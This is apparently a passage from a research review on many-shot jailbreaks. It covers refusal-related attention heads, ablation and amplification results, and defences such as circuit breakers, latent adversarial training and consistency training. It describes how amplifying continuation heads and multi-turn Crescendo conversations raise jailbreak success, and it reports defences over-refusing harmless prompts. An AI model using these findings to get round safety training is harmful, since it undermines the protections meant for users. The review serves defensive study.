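The late attention heads bring in the wrong labels. To find which ones, Halawi and colleagues scored each head by how much more it attends to the labels of earlier examples in the query's class than to the labels of other examples. They call the high scorers false induction heads, because these heads find a similar earlier example and copy the wrong label that followed it. On a toy dataset, the top five heads raised the wrong label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while for random sets of five heads the difference averaged close to zero.

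Setting the output of those five heads (about 1 per cent of GPT-J's total) to zero narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by an average of 38.9 per cent over the 14 datasets. Applied to the average gap of 28 points, that is about 11 points. Removing random heads barely helped and sometimes widened the gap. With correct examples, removing the five heads lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on average, but by 6 points on Ethos, a hate-speech dataset. When only half the examples had wrong labels, the gap narrowed by 15 per cent.

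The researchers think this suggests that models often process normal and abnormal behaviour differently. That would favour separate mechanisms for good and bad demonstrations, but the result can be explained without them. The score doesn't detect falsehood. A head that copies the labels of similar examples should copy correct ones just as readily, and removing it when the labels are correct does little harm because the earlier layers have already reached the right answer.

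One of their checks fits this explanation. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" and gave wrong examples, the earlier layers no longer did better than chance, since only the examples gave those labels a meaning.

A similar asymmetry could hold for jailbreaks. A chat model can refuse a harmful request without any examples, just as GPT-J can classify many reviews without them. If some heads copy compliance from harmful demonstrations, removing those heads might restore refusal and barely reduce accuracy on familiar tasks. Accuracy could fall much more on an unfamiliar task that the model must learn from the prompt. Testing only familiar tasks would then make general copying heads look specific to harm.

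### Heads that work against refusal

The attack in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* exploits a model's tendency to continue the text it is given. The researchers patched activations one attention head at a time between prompts that Llama-2-7B-Chat refused and attack versions that it answered. They then ran attacks while zeroing each of the ten heads with the largest patching effects, to separate safety heads from continuation heads. Removing a continuation head makes attacks succeed less often.

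Amplifying the heads had the opposite effect to removing them. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the researchers multiplied the output of selected heads by five.

| Benchmark | No change | One safety head | Three safety heads | One continuation head | Three continuation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 11.7% | 4.4% | 53.9% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 21.0% | 16.0% | 53.0% | 63.0% |
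| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 41.0% | 16.0% | 88.0% | 92.0% |

The researchers describe the jailbreak as a competition between the drive to continue text, learned in pre-training, and safety behaviour learned later. This resembles the idea that demonstrations work through a general mechanism and then override refusal. But the researchers defined continuation heads only by their effect on attacks. They did not score these heads as induction or function-vector heads, or test whether a model without them could still learn from examples.

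The safety heads also did different jobs in different models. The researchers adapted the test by Zhao and colleagues in which an acceptance word means "harmful" and a refusal word means "harmless". In Llama, removing the safety heads cut the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0 to 51.5 per cent, so these heads help the model recognise harm. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing them had no effect. Amplifying them fivefold cut the share from 97.1 to 44.6 per cent because the model then tended to give the refusal word whatever the question, so these heads produce refusals. An overlap with learning heads could therefore mean different things in each model.

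The researchers steered the models towards their safety heads and away from their continuation heads and measured some side effects, but they did not test learning from examples. In Qwen, steering reduced the success rate of attacks on JailbreakBench from 36 to 9 per cent and changed a general knowledge score by no more than about 2 points. The score for following instructions fell from 72.5 to 61.6 per cent. Steering with random heads also lowered that score, to 65.1 per cent, so most of the loss did not come from the particular heads chosen.

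In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that work against refusal in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the model was going to refuse. In poorly aligned models, the predicted likelihood of refusal rose as the model worked through a harmful request and stayed high for most of the reasoning. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the reasoning. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

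Those markers are nearly the same in every conversation, so Yin and colleagues suspected that attention heads were carrying information from earlier text that changed the model's behaviour. They fed each head's output at that position separately into the probe. A small number of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, lowered the probe's reading, and they called these refusal suppression heads. Removing 3 per cent of heads reduced the success rate of harmful requests to below 10 per cent. They note that ablating too many heads makes the text collapse.

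Neither study placed many demonstrations in the prompt. The continuation heads respond to an instruction to continue, and the refusal suppression heads act at the end of the model's own reasoning. Harmful demonstrations might activate either kind of head, since in both cases earlier text overrides a tendency to refuse, but no one has measured whether they do.

### When no single head matters

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, removed each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time and saw no change in how often the model refused harmful requests. The removals did alter the model's predictions, so the intervention was working. Removing all the heads in a layer at once also left refusal at 100 per cent for most layers.

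Heavier damage stopped the refusals, but the model produced gibberish instead of complying, both when it lost its first attention layer and when it lost all attention. With all attention removed, it gave the same meaningless string to harmful and harmless prompts. Counting only refusal phrases would have misclassified this output as a successful attack.

Kwon also searched for a single direction that would predict whether the model refuses. The best one separated refused from answered requests with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a probe using the whole activation reached about 0.85. Steering along a direction chosen to separate the two did not restore refusal. A version of the ablation test on a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model also found no component whose removal selectively stopped refusal. The tests on these models found no compact refusal circuit among the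 heads, layers and directions examined. Individual feed-forward neurons remain untested, as do sparse features, which are learned directions that each tend to represent one concept.

Kwon's result seems to contradict that of Zhou and colleagues, but Zhou and colleagues' own results help explain the difference. One head in Llama-2-7B-Chat had a large effect when they flattened its attention but almost none when they shrank its output. Some of the heads Kwon removed might have shown an effect if Kwon had flattened their attention instead.

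The prompts also differed. Kwon tested plain harmful requests, which the model refused every time, so losing one head could weaken refusal without making the model comply. The experiments on continuation heads removed safety heads during attacks, when the model was already close to answering and slightly weaker refusal could change the outcome. Refusal could therefore depend on many heads for plain requests and on a few during attacks. Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack, so a search for safety heads on plain requests could miss the ones that harmful demonstrations overcome.

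The same paper has evidence that harmful text can influence a model through a general mechanism. Kwon studied an attack that supplies the opening words of the model's reply, and cut the attention from the first few generated tokens to those words. Refusals rose from 3 to 24 per cent, against 1 per cent when the cut removed an equal amount of attention to other text. In the base model, which has no safety training to suppress, the same cut reduced harmful content from 64 to 25 per cent, while the control left it at 64. The attack therefore relies largely on how any language model conditions on recent text. The result may not apply to demonstrations, which are longer and further from the reply, but it is the clearest case here of a jailbreak that works through a general mechanism.

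### How much overlap would chance produce?

Suppose a researcher ranks the 1,024 heads of Llama 2 7B twice, once for safety and once for learning from examples, and keeps the top 20 each time. That is the 2 per cent cut-off that Yin and Steinhardt used. If the two lists were unrelated, each head on the first would have a 20 in 1,024 chance of appearing on the second, so the lists would share $20 \times 20/1024 \approx 0.4$ heads on average. The probability of sharing exactly $k$ heads is

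$$P(k) = \binom{20}{k}\binom{1004}{20-k}\bigg/\binom{1024}{20}$$

This gives a 67.2 per cent chance of no shared heads, 27.3 per cent of one and 5.0 per cent of two. The chance of three or more is only about 0.6 per cent, so finding three looks like strong evidence that the lists are related.

The calculation assumes that a head's layer doesn't affect its chance of being on either list, but each kind of head clusters at certain depths. The next table repeats the calculation with both lists restricted to the same block of layers.

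| Layers that both lists draw on | Heads available | Average shared | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 1,024 | 0.4 | 0.6% |
| The same 16 | 512 | 0.8 | 3.8% |
| The same 8 | 256 | 1.6 | 20% |

Three shared heads would be unsurprising if both lists came from the same eight layers. A better baseline would draw two random lists of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the original list.

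### Why overlap can't settle the question

Even an overlap far above chance would not show that the shared heads do the same job in both cases. A head that carries information from the user's last sentence to the end of the prompt would help the model refuse a request and complete a translation. It could rank highly on both lists even if it carried different information and wrote to a different direction each time. Ablation scores also favour heads whose removal damages any kind of output, which makes the overlap harder to interpret.

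A lack of overlap is just as hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues measured the same property in the same model with two kinds of ablation and got two top-ten lists of safety heads that were almost entirely different. A list of safety heads and a list of function-vector heads can therefore differ even if the two functions aren't separate. Researchers should compare the overlap between these lists with how much each list overlaps with itself when they change the prompts or the ablation. They should also compare the scores of all the heads, not just the top 20, because the scores can be correlated even when the lists share no heads, as Yin and Steinhardt found.

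Comparing function-vector heads with safety heads, which help a model refuse, does not show whether harmful and benign demonstrations use the same mechanism. Both kinds of demonstration could act through the same function-vector heads, with the harmful ones then overpowering a separate set of safety heads. The two sets of heads would not overlap, even though the demonstrations shared a mechanism. To test for this, researchers would have to compare the heads that respond to harmful demonstrations with those that respond to benign ones.

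None of the studies above makes that comparison on demonstrations matched for format and length, or measures safety heads and function-vector heads together on such prompts. The closest substitute would be to compare the safety scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat with the function-vector scores for its base model. This would be reasonable as a first look, because both models have the same layout of heads and the chat model stayed safe when its attention weights were replaced with the base model's. But the prompt formats would differ, since the safety scores come from single harmful requests and the function-vector scores from lists of short examples.

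## What representation rerouting defences show about separability

Researchers can also look for shared mechanisms by training a model to stop one behaviour and checking whether the other survives. Representation rerouting suits this test because it changes a model's internal states directly, whereas refusal training supervises only its replies. Rerouting pushes the states behind harmful output away from their original direction, and its best-known form is called circuit breakers.

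### Two datasets and two losses

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that refusal training teaches a model to enter a refusing state but leaves in place the states that produce harmful text, so an attack that gets past the refusal can still reach them. Rerouting aims to make those states unusable.

The method needs two datasets. The circuit breaker set contains text that produces the internal states that the method should disrupt. Zou and colleagues had an uncensored model write harmful requests and replies in many categories, and removed any that closely resembled the HarmBench requests they later used for testing. The retain set contains text that the model should process as before. It includes instructional conversations, harmless questions that sound unsafe and, for Llama 3, extra examples of refusal.

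A chat model that refuses well is hard to put into a harmful state because harmful requests trigger refusal first. Zou and colleagues got around this by removing the requests from the circuit breaker set and keeping only the harmful replies.

Training uses a frozen copy of the original model, $\mathcal{M}$, and a second copy, $\mathcal{M}_{cb}$, which starts out identical and learns. At each step the researchers draw a batch $x_s$ from the circuit breaker set and a batch $x_r$ from the retain set, and compute

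$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\cos\big(\mathrm{rep}_{\mathcal{M}}(x_s),\ \mathrm{rep}_{\mathcal{M}_{cb}}(x_s)\big)\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \big\lVert \mathrm{rep}_{\mathcal{M}}(x_r) - \mathrm{rep}_{\mathcal{M}_{cb}}(x_r)\big\rVert_2$$

Here $\mathrm{rep}(x)$ is a model's activations on text $x$ at chosen layers (10 and 20 in these experiments). The cosine is 1 when the old and new activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The rerouting loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ therefore starts at 1 and falls to 0 once the activations are at right angles, and turning them further doesn't lower it. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the distance between old and new activations on ordinary text, so any change there increases it.

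The total loss is a weighted sum whose weights change during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\mathcal{L}_s + c_r\mathcal{L}_r, \qquad c_s = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

where $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ sets the overall scale. For Llama-3-8B, $\alpha$ was 10 and $T$ was 150. The weight on rerouting fell from 10 to 5 while the weight on retention rose from 0 to 5. Neglecting retention at the start costs little, because the two copies are still identical and $\mathcal{L}_r$ is zero anyway.

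The loss does not specify where the harmful states should go. Zou and colleagues also tried sending them to one fixed random direction, but that version failed to converge. A rerouted model that begins a harmful answer often stops partway and starts producing nonsense.

### What the method acts on

Neither loss depends on what led the model to produce harmful text. Zou and colleagues reason that the representation behind a harmful reply doesn't depend on the attack that elicited it, so a developer doesn't have to anticipate every attack. The method also has no term for the attention heads that read demonstrations. If a hundred demonstrations lead a model to begin a harmful reply, rerouting should disrupt the reply without interfering with whatever the model learned from them.

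The division may be less clear-cut than this. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to both the user's and the assistant's text, and a many-shot prompt consists largely of text like that in the circuit breaker set. They also gave the original and rerouted versions of Llama-3-8B the opening words of a harmful reply. From layer 10 onwards, the two models' activations diverged while they were still processing those words.

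Harmful demonstrations might therefore trigger rerouting as the model reads them. This would scramble the activations at those positions, leaving later attention heads little useful information to copy forward. Rerouting would still stop the attack, but by preventing the model from learning from the harmful examples. Zou and colleagues did not test prompts with many demonstrations, so they could not tell which of these happens.

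### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which they had used in training. The table gives the average share of harmful requests the models answered across these ten tests, and their scores for ordinary use.

| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, rerouted | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
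| Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Harmless user requests refused | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

These results were strong for 2024, but *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) soon showed that the tests had overestimated robustness against attackers who can directly alter the vectors that represent the model's input.

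Zou and colleagues also trained the defence on one category of harm at a time, and the model resisted attacks best in the category used for training. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over to other categories better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. So even if the method doesn't depend on the attack, it depends on how well the circuit breaker set covers the harmful states the model can reach.

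A simpler defence in the same paper matters more for separability. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect harmful replies from the model's activations and stop them. Across five tests, Llama-3-8B answered 32.6 per cent of harmful requests without a defence, 6.8 per cent with the classifier and 3.1 per cent with rerouting. Both defences refused the same share of harmless requests. The attackers did not know about the classifier, so it had an easier test. But the classifier did not change the model's weights, so it can't have changed how the model learns from examples. A defence can block harmful output as long as harmful replies are recognisable while the model writes them, so its success is very little evidence of how the model came to write them.

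### Conversations with several turns

Zou and colleagues concentrated on single-turn attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced human testers held conversations with defended versions of Llama-3-8B for up to 30 minutes per attempt. The table compares their success on 240 HarmBench requests with that of automated single-turn attacks. Cygnet is a model from Zou and colleagues that combines rerouting with other ways of controlling representations.

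| Defence | Automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| Cygnet | 0% (in its developers' own tests) | 70.4% |

The comparison changes two things at once, because human testers replaced attack programs and conversations replaced single prompts. About 92 per cent of the successful attempts used more than one turn, but the testers could use as many turns as they liked, so some of those attempts might also have worked in one.

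The testers also reported that a rerouted model would respond to certain words with gibberish, and that one such response spoiled the rest of the conversation. One tester said that even a general question about what doctors do could trigger this, but the tester mentioned a virology model and may have meant a different defence that the same group tested. These are impressions from an optional survey, but they suggest that rerouting can damage harmless conversations on related topics in ways that the original paper's benchmarks missed.

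In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of the rerouted Llama-3-8B. They attacked it with Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. Automated versions of Crescendo succeeded in 54.2 per cent of attempts, only slightly less often than against the original model. This figure is not directly comparable with the 3.8 per cent from Zou and colleagues, because the two studies used different harmful requests and different methods of judging replies.

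Because the automated judge was sometimes wrong, the researchers studied five successful attacks that they had carried out by hand. They kept the final harmful reply fixed and fed it to the model with only the last turn of the conversation, then the last two, and so on up to the whole conversation. They also trained a classifier on the model's activations to tell circuit breaker text from retain text, which it did with 99.9 per cent accuracy on single-turn examples. As more turns came before the reply, the classifier labelled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. In most cases the share fell sharply when the second turn was added.

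The wording of the reply stayed the same, so the conversation must have changed how the model represented it. Given the whole conversation, the model represented the reply more like ordinary text than like the text it had learned to reroute. "Harmful" here means only that the activations resemble those on the circuit breaker set. But the training relies on that resemblance, so the result helps explain why the defence failed.

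Bullwinkel and colleagues also placed the whole conversation inside a single user message, which removed the markers showing that the assistant had written the earlier replies. The classifier's readings were nearly identical. At least for this attack, it doesn't seem to matter whether those replies are marked as the assistant's, so the result gives no support to a persona explanation based on the assistant's past behaviour.

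The implications for many-shot jailbreaking are less clear, because each Crescendo turn looks innocent while a many-shot prompt is full of openly harmful text. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* found that the representation of a harmful request moved towards the benign side as demonstrations accumulated, so the reply might escape rerouting in the same way. But Chua and colleagues found that models often represent their own replies as harmful even when they did not represent the request that way, so rerouting could still catch those replies. None of these studies tested a rerouted model on prompts with many harmful demonstrations.

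### Retraining on longer conversations

If rerouting failed on long conversations because its training set contained none, adding some should help. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added harmful multi-turn dialogues to the circuit breaker training set, retrained Llama-3-8B and tested it against three multi-turn attacks.

| Measure | Original | Rerouting with multi-turn data | X-Boundary |
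|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack success | 58.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| RedQueen success | 25.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Crescendo success | 34.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 6.8% | 23.6% | 8.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused (PHTest) | 13.7% | 52.0% | 28.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.3% | 67.7% | 67.9% |

The training dialogues come from the work that introduced ActorAttack, but the other two attacks also became much less successful. Much of the earlier failure therefore probably came from missing training data. The training also sharply increased refusals of harmless prompts, although the general knowledge score hardly changed.

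Lu and colleagues traced the extra refusals to harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as the health effects of a drug. In the retrained model, the representations of these questions and their answers were mixed up with those of harmful ones. Their own method, X-Boundary, keeps the two losses of rerouting and adds a third:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sep} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\cos\big(\mathrm{rep}_{\mathcal{M}_{cb}}(x^{r}),\ \mathrm{rep}_{\mathcal{M}}(x^{b})\big)\Big)$$

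where $x^{r}$ is a harmful request with a refusal and $x^{b}$ is a harmless but sensitive question with a helpful answer. Rerouting tends to send harmful states towards refusal states, so pushing refusals away from the sensitive answers also separates those answers from harmful ones. On XSTest, this removed most of the extra refusals with no loss of resistance to attacks. On PHTest, the model still refused about twice as many harmless prompts as the original.

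After the first round of retraining, resistance to long attacks conflicted with helpfulness on sensitive topics. Adding one loss term removed much of that conflict, so it came largely from the way the researchers had trained the model. A side effect of retraining therefore does not prove that two behaviours share a mechanism.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training also works on internal states, but it trains the model to refuse despite disturbances to them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into early layers $f$ and later layers $g$. An adversary then adds a perturbation $\delta$ between them, chosen to make a harmful reply $r$ to a request $x$ more likely and a refusal $c$ less likely:

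$$\mathcal{L}_{attack} = -\log P\big(r \mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big) - \log\Big(1-P\big(c \mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)\Big), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

The bound $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation. The model then trains on the same expression with $r$ and $c$ swapped, so it learns to refuse while the perturbation is present. A further term keeps its unperturbed predictions on ordinary conversations close to the original model's. The Llama experiments perturbed four layers.

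They perturbed only the prompt positions, so $\delta$ stands in for anything a prompt might write into the residual stream there, including what attention heads carry over from demonstrations. The adversary can reproduce the effect of an attack without the researchers writing one. In principle, a model trained this way could process harmful demonstrations as before and still refuse, provided their effect stays within the range of perturbations it was trained on.

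Sheshadri and colleagues tested many-shot jailbreaking combined with an optimised suffix. The attack's success rate was 16.5 per cent on Llama-3-8B, 3.3 per cent after refusal training and 0 per cent after the full method, which also perturbed the model's input vectors. The training data consisted of harmful requests, each paired with a harmful reply and a refusal, so a defence can apparently make this attack less successful without training on long prompts of demonstrations.

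The result is weaker than it looks because the paper reports only one success rate for the attack, which isn't enough to tell whether the method flattened the slope or only raised the intercept, as ordinary safety training does. The rate also depends on the automated judge. The many-shot attack's success rate on the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat was 20.8 per cent with one judge and 94.9 per cent with another.

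The full method slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from 63.8 to 61.3 per cent, while refusal training alone left it unchanged. The model still complied with 99.8 per cent of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a version that drops the adversary's target. It reports better resistance to jailbreaks without loss of utility or excessive refusals.

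### What success and failure would show

If a rerouted model resisted long prompts of harmful demonstrations and still learned ordinary tasks from examples as well as before, that would show that training can separate harmful from benign in-context learning, though both could still use the same attention heads. The result would be compatible with Anil and colleagues' hypothesis of shared mechanisms, but it would suggest that they were too pessimistic about how much protection would impair ordinary in-context learning.

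Rerouting could fail on many-shot prompts for at least two reasons. If harmful demonstrations work through general learning machinery, they may put the model in much the same state as any other task learned from examples. There would then be no distinctive harmful state to reroute, and pushing the model away from the shared state would also damage ordinary in-context learning. Alternatively, the training set may have lacked many-shot prompts. Retraining on multi-turn data worked well enough to make the second explanation plausible for escalating conversations, but it still needs to be tested for many-shot prompts.

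The natural next step would be to add many-shot prompts to the circuit breaker set. If the attack then failed and ordinary learning survived, the lack of those prompts would explain why the attack had worked before. If the model became resistant only by losing its ability to learn from examples, that would be evidence for shared mechanisms, though the history of X-Boundary suggests trying a more precise loss before drawing that conclusion.

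### Benign tests that would make the result informative

Testing separability requires measuring ordinary in-context learning, which general benchmarks do poorly. Some usually include a few worked examples in the prompt, but a capable model can answer most of the questions without them. Suppose a model scores 78 per cent without examples and 80 per cent with them. A defence that destroyed its ability to learn from examples would lower its score by two points, about as much as latent adversarial training lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU.

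The tests should use tasks that a model can't do without the examples, such as sorting sentences into two groups with arbitrary labels. If $A(n)$ is accuracy with $n$ examples, the quantity to compare before and after training is the gain from the examples,

$$G(n) = A(n) - A(0)$$

On a two-label task, a model's accuracy might rise from 50 per cent with no examples to 90 per cent with them, so losing the ability to learn from examples would lower it by 40 points. Researchers would need to count refusals and gibberish separately from wrong labels, since a model that refuses to answer may still have learned from the examples. They should also use benign prompts as long as the attacks and in the same conversational format. Otherwise, a defence that made the model refuse in any long conversation could appear to preserve benign in-context learning.

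Some of the tasks should look harmful, such as learning from examples to sort abusive messages by an arbitrary rule or to label harmful requests by type for a moderation team. These tasks matter because rerouting may respond to the text of the demonstrations as the model reads them. To separate that from ordinary over-refusal, the researchers would also have to check that the model can handle the same material when given instructions instead of examples.

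| Many-shot attack | Neutral tasks learned from examples | Harmful-looking tasks learned from examples | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Intact | Intact | Training can separate the two effects; the heads may still be shared |
| Fails | Intact | Damaged | The defence blocks learning from text that looks harmful, whatever the task |
| Fails | Damaged | Damaged | Shared machinery, or training that was too blunt |
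| Succeeds | Intact | Intact | The defence did not reach these prompts; retrain before concluding anything |

None of the evaluations of rerouting or latent adversarial training described above includes such tests. They measure general ability, conversation and refusals of harmless requests. The retain sets don't target learning from examples either, so nothing in the training specifically protects it. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, which proposes a different kind of defence, lists preserving in-context generalisation as a design goal. Its defence therefore keeps the user's demonstrations and adds benign ones, instead of deleting those it detects as harmful. Ackerman and Panickssery did test learning from examples, but on a model fine-tuned against many-shot attacks.

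## What fine-tuning against many-shot attacks shows, and what each view implies for defence

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against many-shot attacks, the most direct test so far of whether training can remove harmful in-context learning while keeping the benign kind.

### Training on attacks that end well

The researchers updated all of the model's layers in a single pass through about 4,000 examples. Some of these were many-shot attacks, which began with at least eight demonstrations of the assistant answering harmful questions or insulting the user, and ended with one more request and an appropriate reply. The researchers computed the training loss only on that last reply, so the model was not trained to produce the harmful or insulting ones.

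The other examples protected ordinary behaviour. They included harmless conversations about science and everyday matters, and a few number-sequence puzzles whose rule the model had to infer from examples.

Half of the attacks used the model's real markers for user and assistant turns. The other half put the whole fake conversation inside one user message, with invented speaker labels. The invented labels matter because a company hosting a model can strip the real markers from user input, a defence called input sanitisation, and attackers can respond by making up substitutes. Anil and colleagues had found that fine-tuning raised the intercept but did not change the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery think they got a different result because they included the invented labels. They report that without those examples, the model did not generalise beyond its training set.

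The test used new examples from the two training sources and two sets of harmful requests from other sources. Two language models judged whether the tested model's replies were appropriate. The table gives the verdicts of one of the two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on replies to the longest prompts, which contained 28 demonstrations for the third harmful set and 48 for the other sets.

| Test set | Source used in training? | Appropriate replies, original model | Appropriate replies, fine-tuned model | Slope after fine-tuning |
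|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | Yes | 56% | 98% | −0.011 |
| Harmful requests 2 | No | 71% | 99% | +0.010 |
| Harmful requests 3 | No | 79% | 96% | +0.002 |
| Insults | Yes | 4% | 100% | +0.001 |

The slope is the change in the logarithm of the model's average per-token prediction error on a bad reply each time the number of demonstrations doubles. A negative slope means extra demonstrations make the bad reply more likely. For insults, fine-tuning moved the slope from −0.013 to about zero.

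The slope on the second harmful set was positive, meaning that longer runs of harmful demonstrations made a harmful reply slightly less likely. If fine-tuning had only made the model more likely to refuse in general, the intercept would have risen but the slope would have stayed negative. The model seems to have learned to use a run of harmful demonstrations as a cue to refuse, which fits its training, where every attack ended in an appropriate reply. If so, it still picks up the pattern in the demonstrations but now responds to it differently.

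On the first harmful set, the slope stayed negative. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would start to work again at about 256 demonstrations, or roughly 32,000 tokens, but they could not test this with their window of 8,192 tokens. This limit seems to come from their set-up, since *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* later tested the same model on 256 demonstrations. Nobody has yet run the fine-tuned version at that length, so the result covers only short attacks.

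Training that targets this attack seems to work better than general training on harmful conversations. The May 2026 paper also tested two general methods, MTSA and MUSE, on the same Llama model with 32 harmful demonstrations. MTSA cut the attack's success rate on HarmBench from 63.5 to 28.0 per cent, and MUSE cut it to 25.0 per cent. The comparison with Ackerman and Panickssery's results is rough because the test requests and judges differ, but the gap is large.

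### What the fine-tuned model could still do

Ackerman and Panickssery tested in-context learning with a parity task. Each example pairs a string of 16 zeros and ones with a string of 16 words, each "even" or "odd", and the model has to produce the words for a new string. The prompt contains 1 to 64 examples and no instructions, so the model can succeed only by learning from the examples. The fine-tuned model scored essentially the same as the original.

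This test avoids the weakness of general benchmarks, but it covers only one synthetic task. The training set also contained number puzzles taught by example, so it directly protected the kind of ability the researchers later tested. Fine-tuning might have impaired translation or classification from examples, or learning from examples that look harmful, without affecting the test results.

Other checks were mostly reassuring. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer harmless requests that sound harmful. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, it scored 7.73 out of 10 and the original scored 7.85, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

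The exception was ordinary long conversations, where judges who saw both models' replies side by side preferred the original's. On real chatbot conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as a judge, chose the original 53 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model 22 per cent. When the judges saw the fine-tuned model's replies alone, they found nothing inappropriate in most of them. Ackerman and Panickssery noticed that the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists, and suspect that training on a larger and more varied set of harmless conversations would fix this. The training therefore changed how the model replies in long benign contexts, even if only in style.

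### Why steering failed where training worked

Ackerman and Panickssery first hoped to separate the two effects by steering. A many-shot prompt contains text presented as the assistant's, and they reasoned that the model might resist if it represented that text as the user's. They added three contrast vectors at many layers and strengths. The first was a "self-recognition" vector from their earlier work on whether a model recognises its own writing. The second contrasted the real user and assistant markers, and the third contrasted text inside the user markers with text inside the assistant markers.

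In every version, the vector was either too weak to stop the jailbreaks or disrupted normal in-context processing along with them. The researchers then added vectors during fine-tuning so that the model could learn what they meant, but no variant reliably beat fine-tuning alone. In one variant, they first gave the model random tokens, half carrying the "user" vector and half the "assistant" vector, and trained it to output the tokens carrying the assistant vector. It learned this perfectly, but the skill did not carry over to refusing many-shot attacks.

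The same paper therefore shows that training can separate harmful from benign in-context learning, but it finds no such separation in the model's representations along the directions tested. This negative result is narrow, because all the meaningful vectors concerned who wrote the text and none represented refusal or a learned task. It counts most against a simple form of the persona view, in which a model resists the attack as soon as it represents the demonstrations as somebody else's words. Even that is uncertain, because the vectors may not have changed what they were meant to change.

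Fine-tuning blocked short many-shot attacks without harming performance on the parity task, but we don't know whether the weight changes responsible are in the heads that read demonstrations or in later layers. Fine-tuning changed every layer, and the researchers did not examine the model's internals afterwards.

### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way with or without irrelevant additions to a prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired a clean prompt, such as a harmful request that the model refuses, with a wrapped version that it answers. Some wrappers used role-play, and others hid the harmful request in a long list of benign ones.

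They compared two methods. Output-level training fine-tunes the model to give its own clean-prompt reply to the wrapped prompt. Activation-level training matches internal states instead, with the loss

$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ is the residual stream at position $t$ and layer $l$ on prompt $p$, $\theta$ are the weights in training and $\theta_0$ the original ones. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. When the researchers tried to match every position, training became unstable.

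On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, attacks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time after output-level training and 38.1 per cent after activation-level training. But the model answered fewer harmless requests that look harmful after output-level training, 75.5 per cent compared with 88.3 per cent. Irpan and colleagues did not try to reduce refusals of harmless requests, but expect that adding suitable harmless data would.

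They also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much of its context, which is the central worry for many-shot jailbreaking. The clean prompt would be the request alone, and the wrapped prompt would be the same request after a hundred demonstrations. If the model responds the same way to both, the demonstrations have no effect. A model that learned this as a general rule would lose in-context learning altogether. Ackerman and Panickssery's method is close to output-level consistency training, except that its target replies came from a dataset and its training mix included number puzzles that reward attention to examples.

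*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extends consistency training to the states inside the feed-forward blocks and to each head's attention pattern. Its results on jailbreak wrappers are less encouraging than those of Irpan and colleagues, possibly because the models and the amount of training differed. Averaged over five open models, attacks using a set of clearly harmful requests succeeded 35 per cent of the time before training, 36 per cent after output-level training and 27 per cent after attention-level training. In Qwen3-4B, attention-level training raised the success rate from 6 to 27 per cent.

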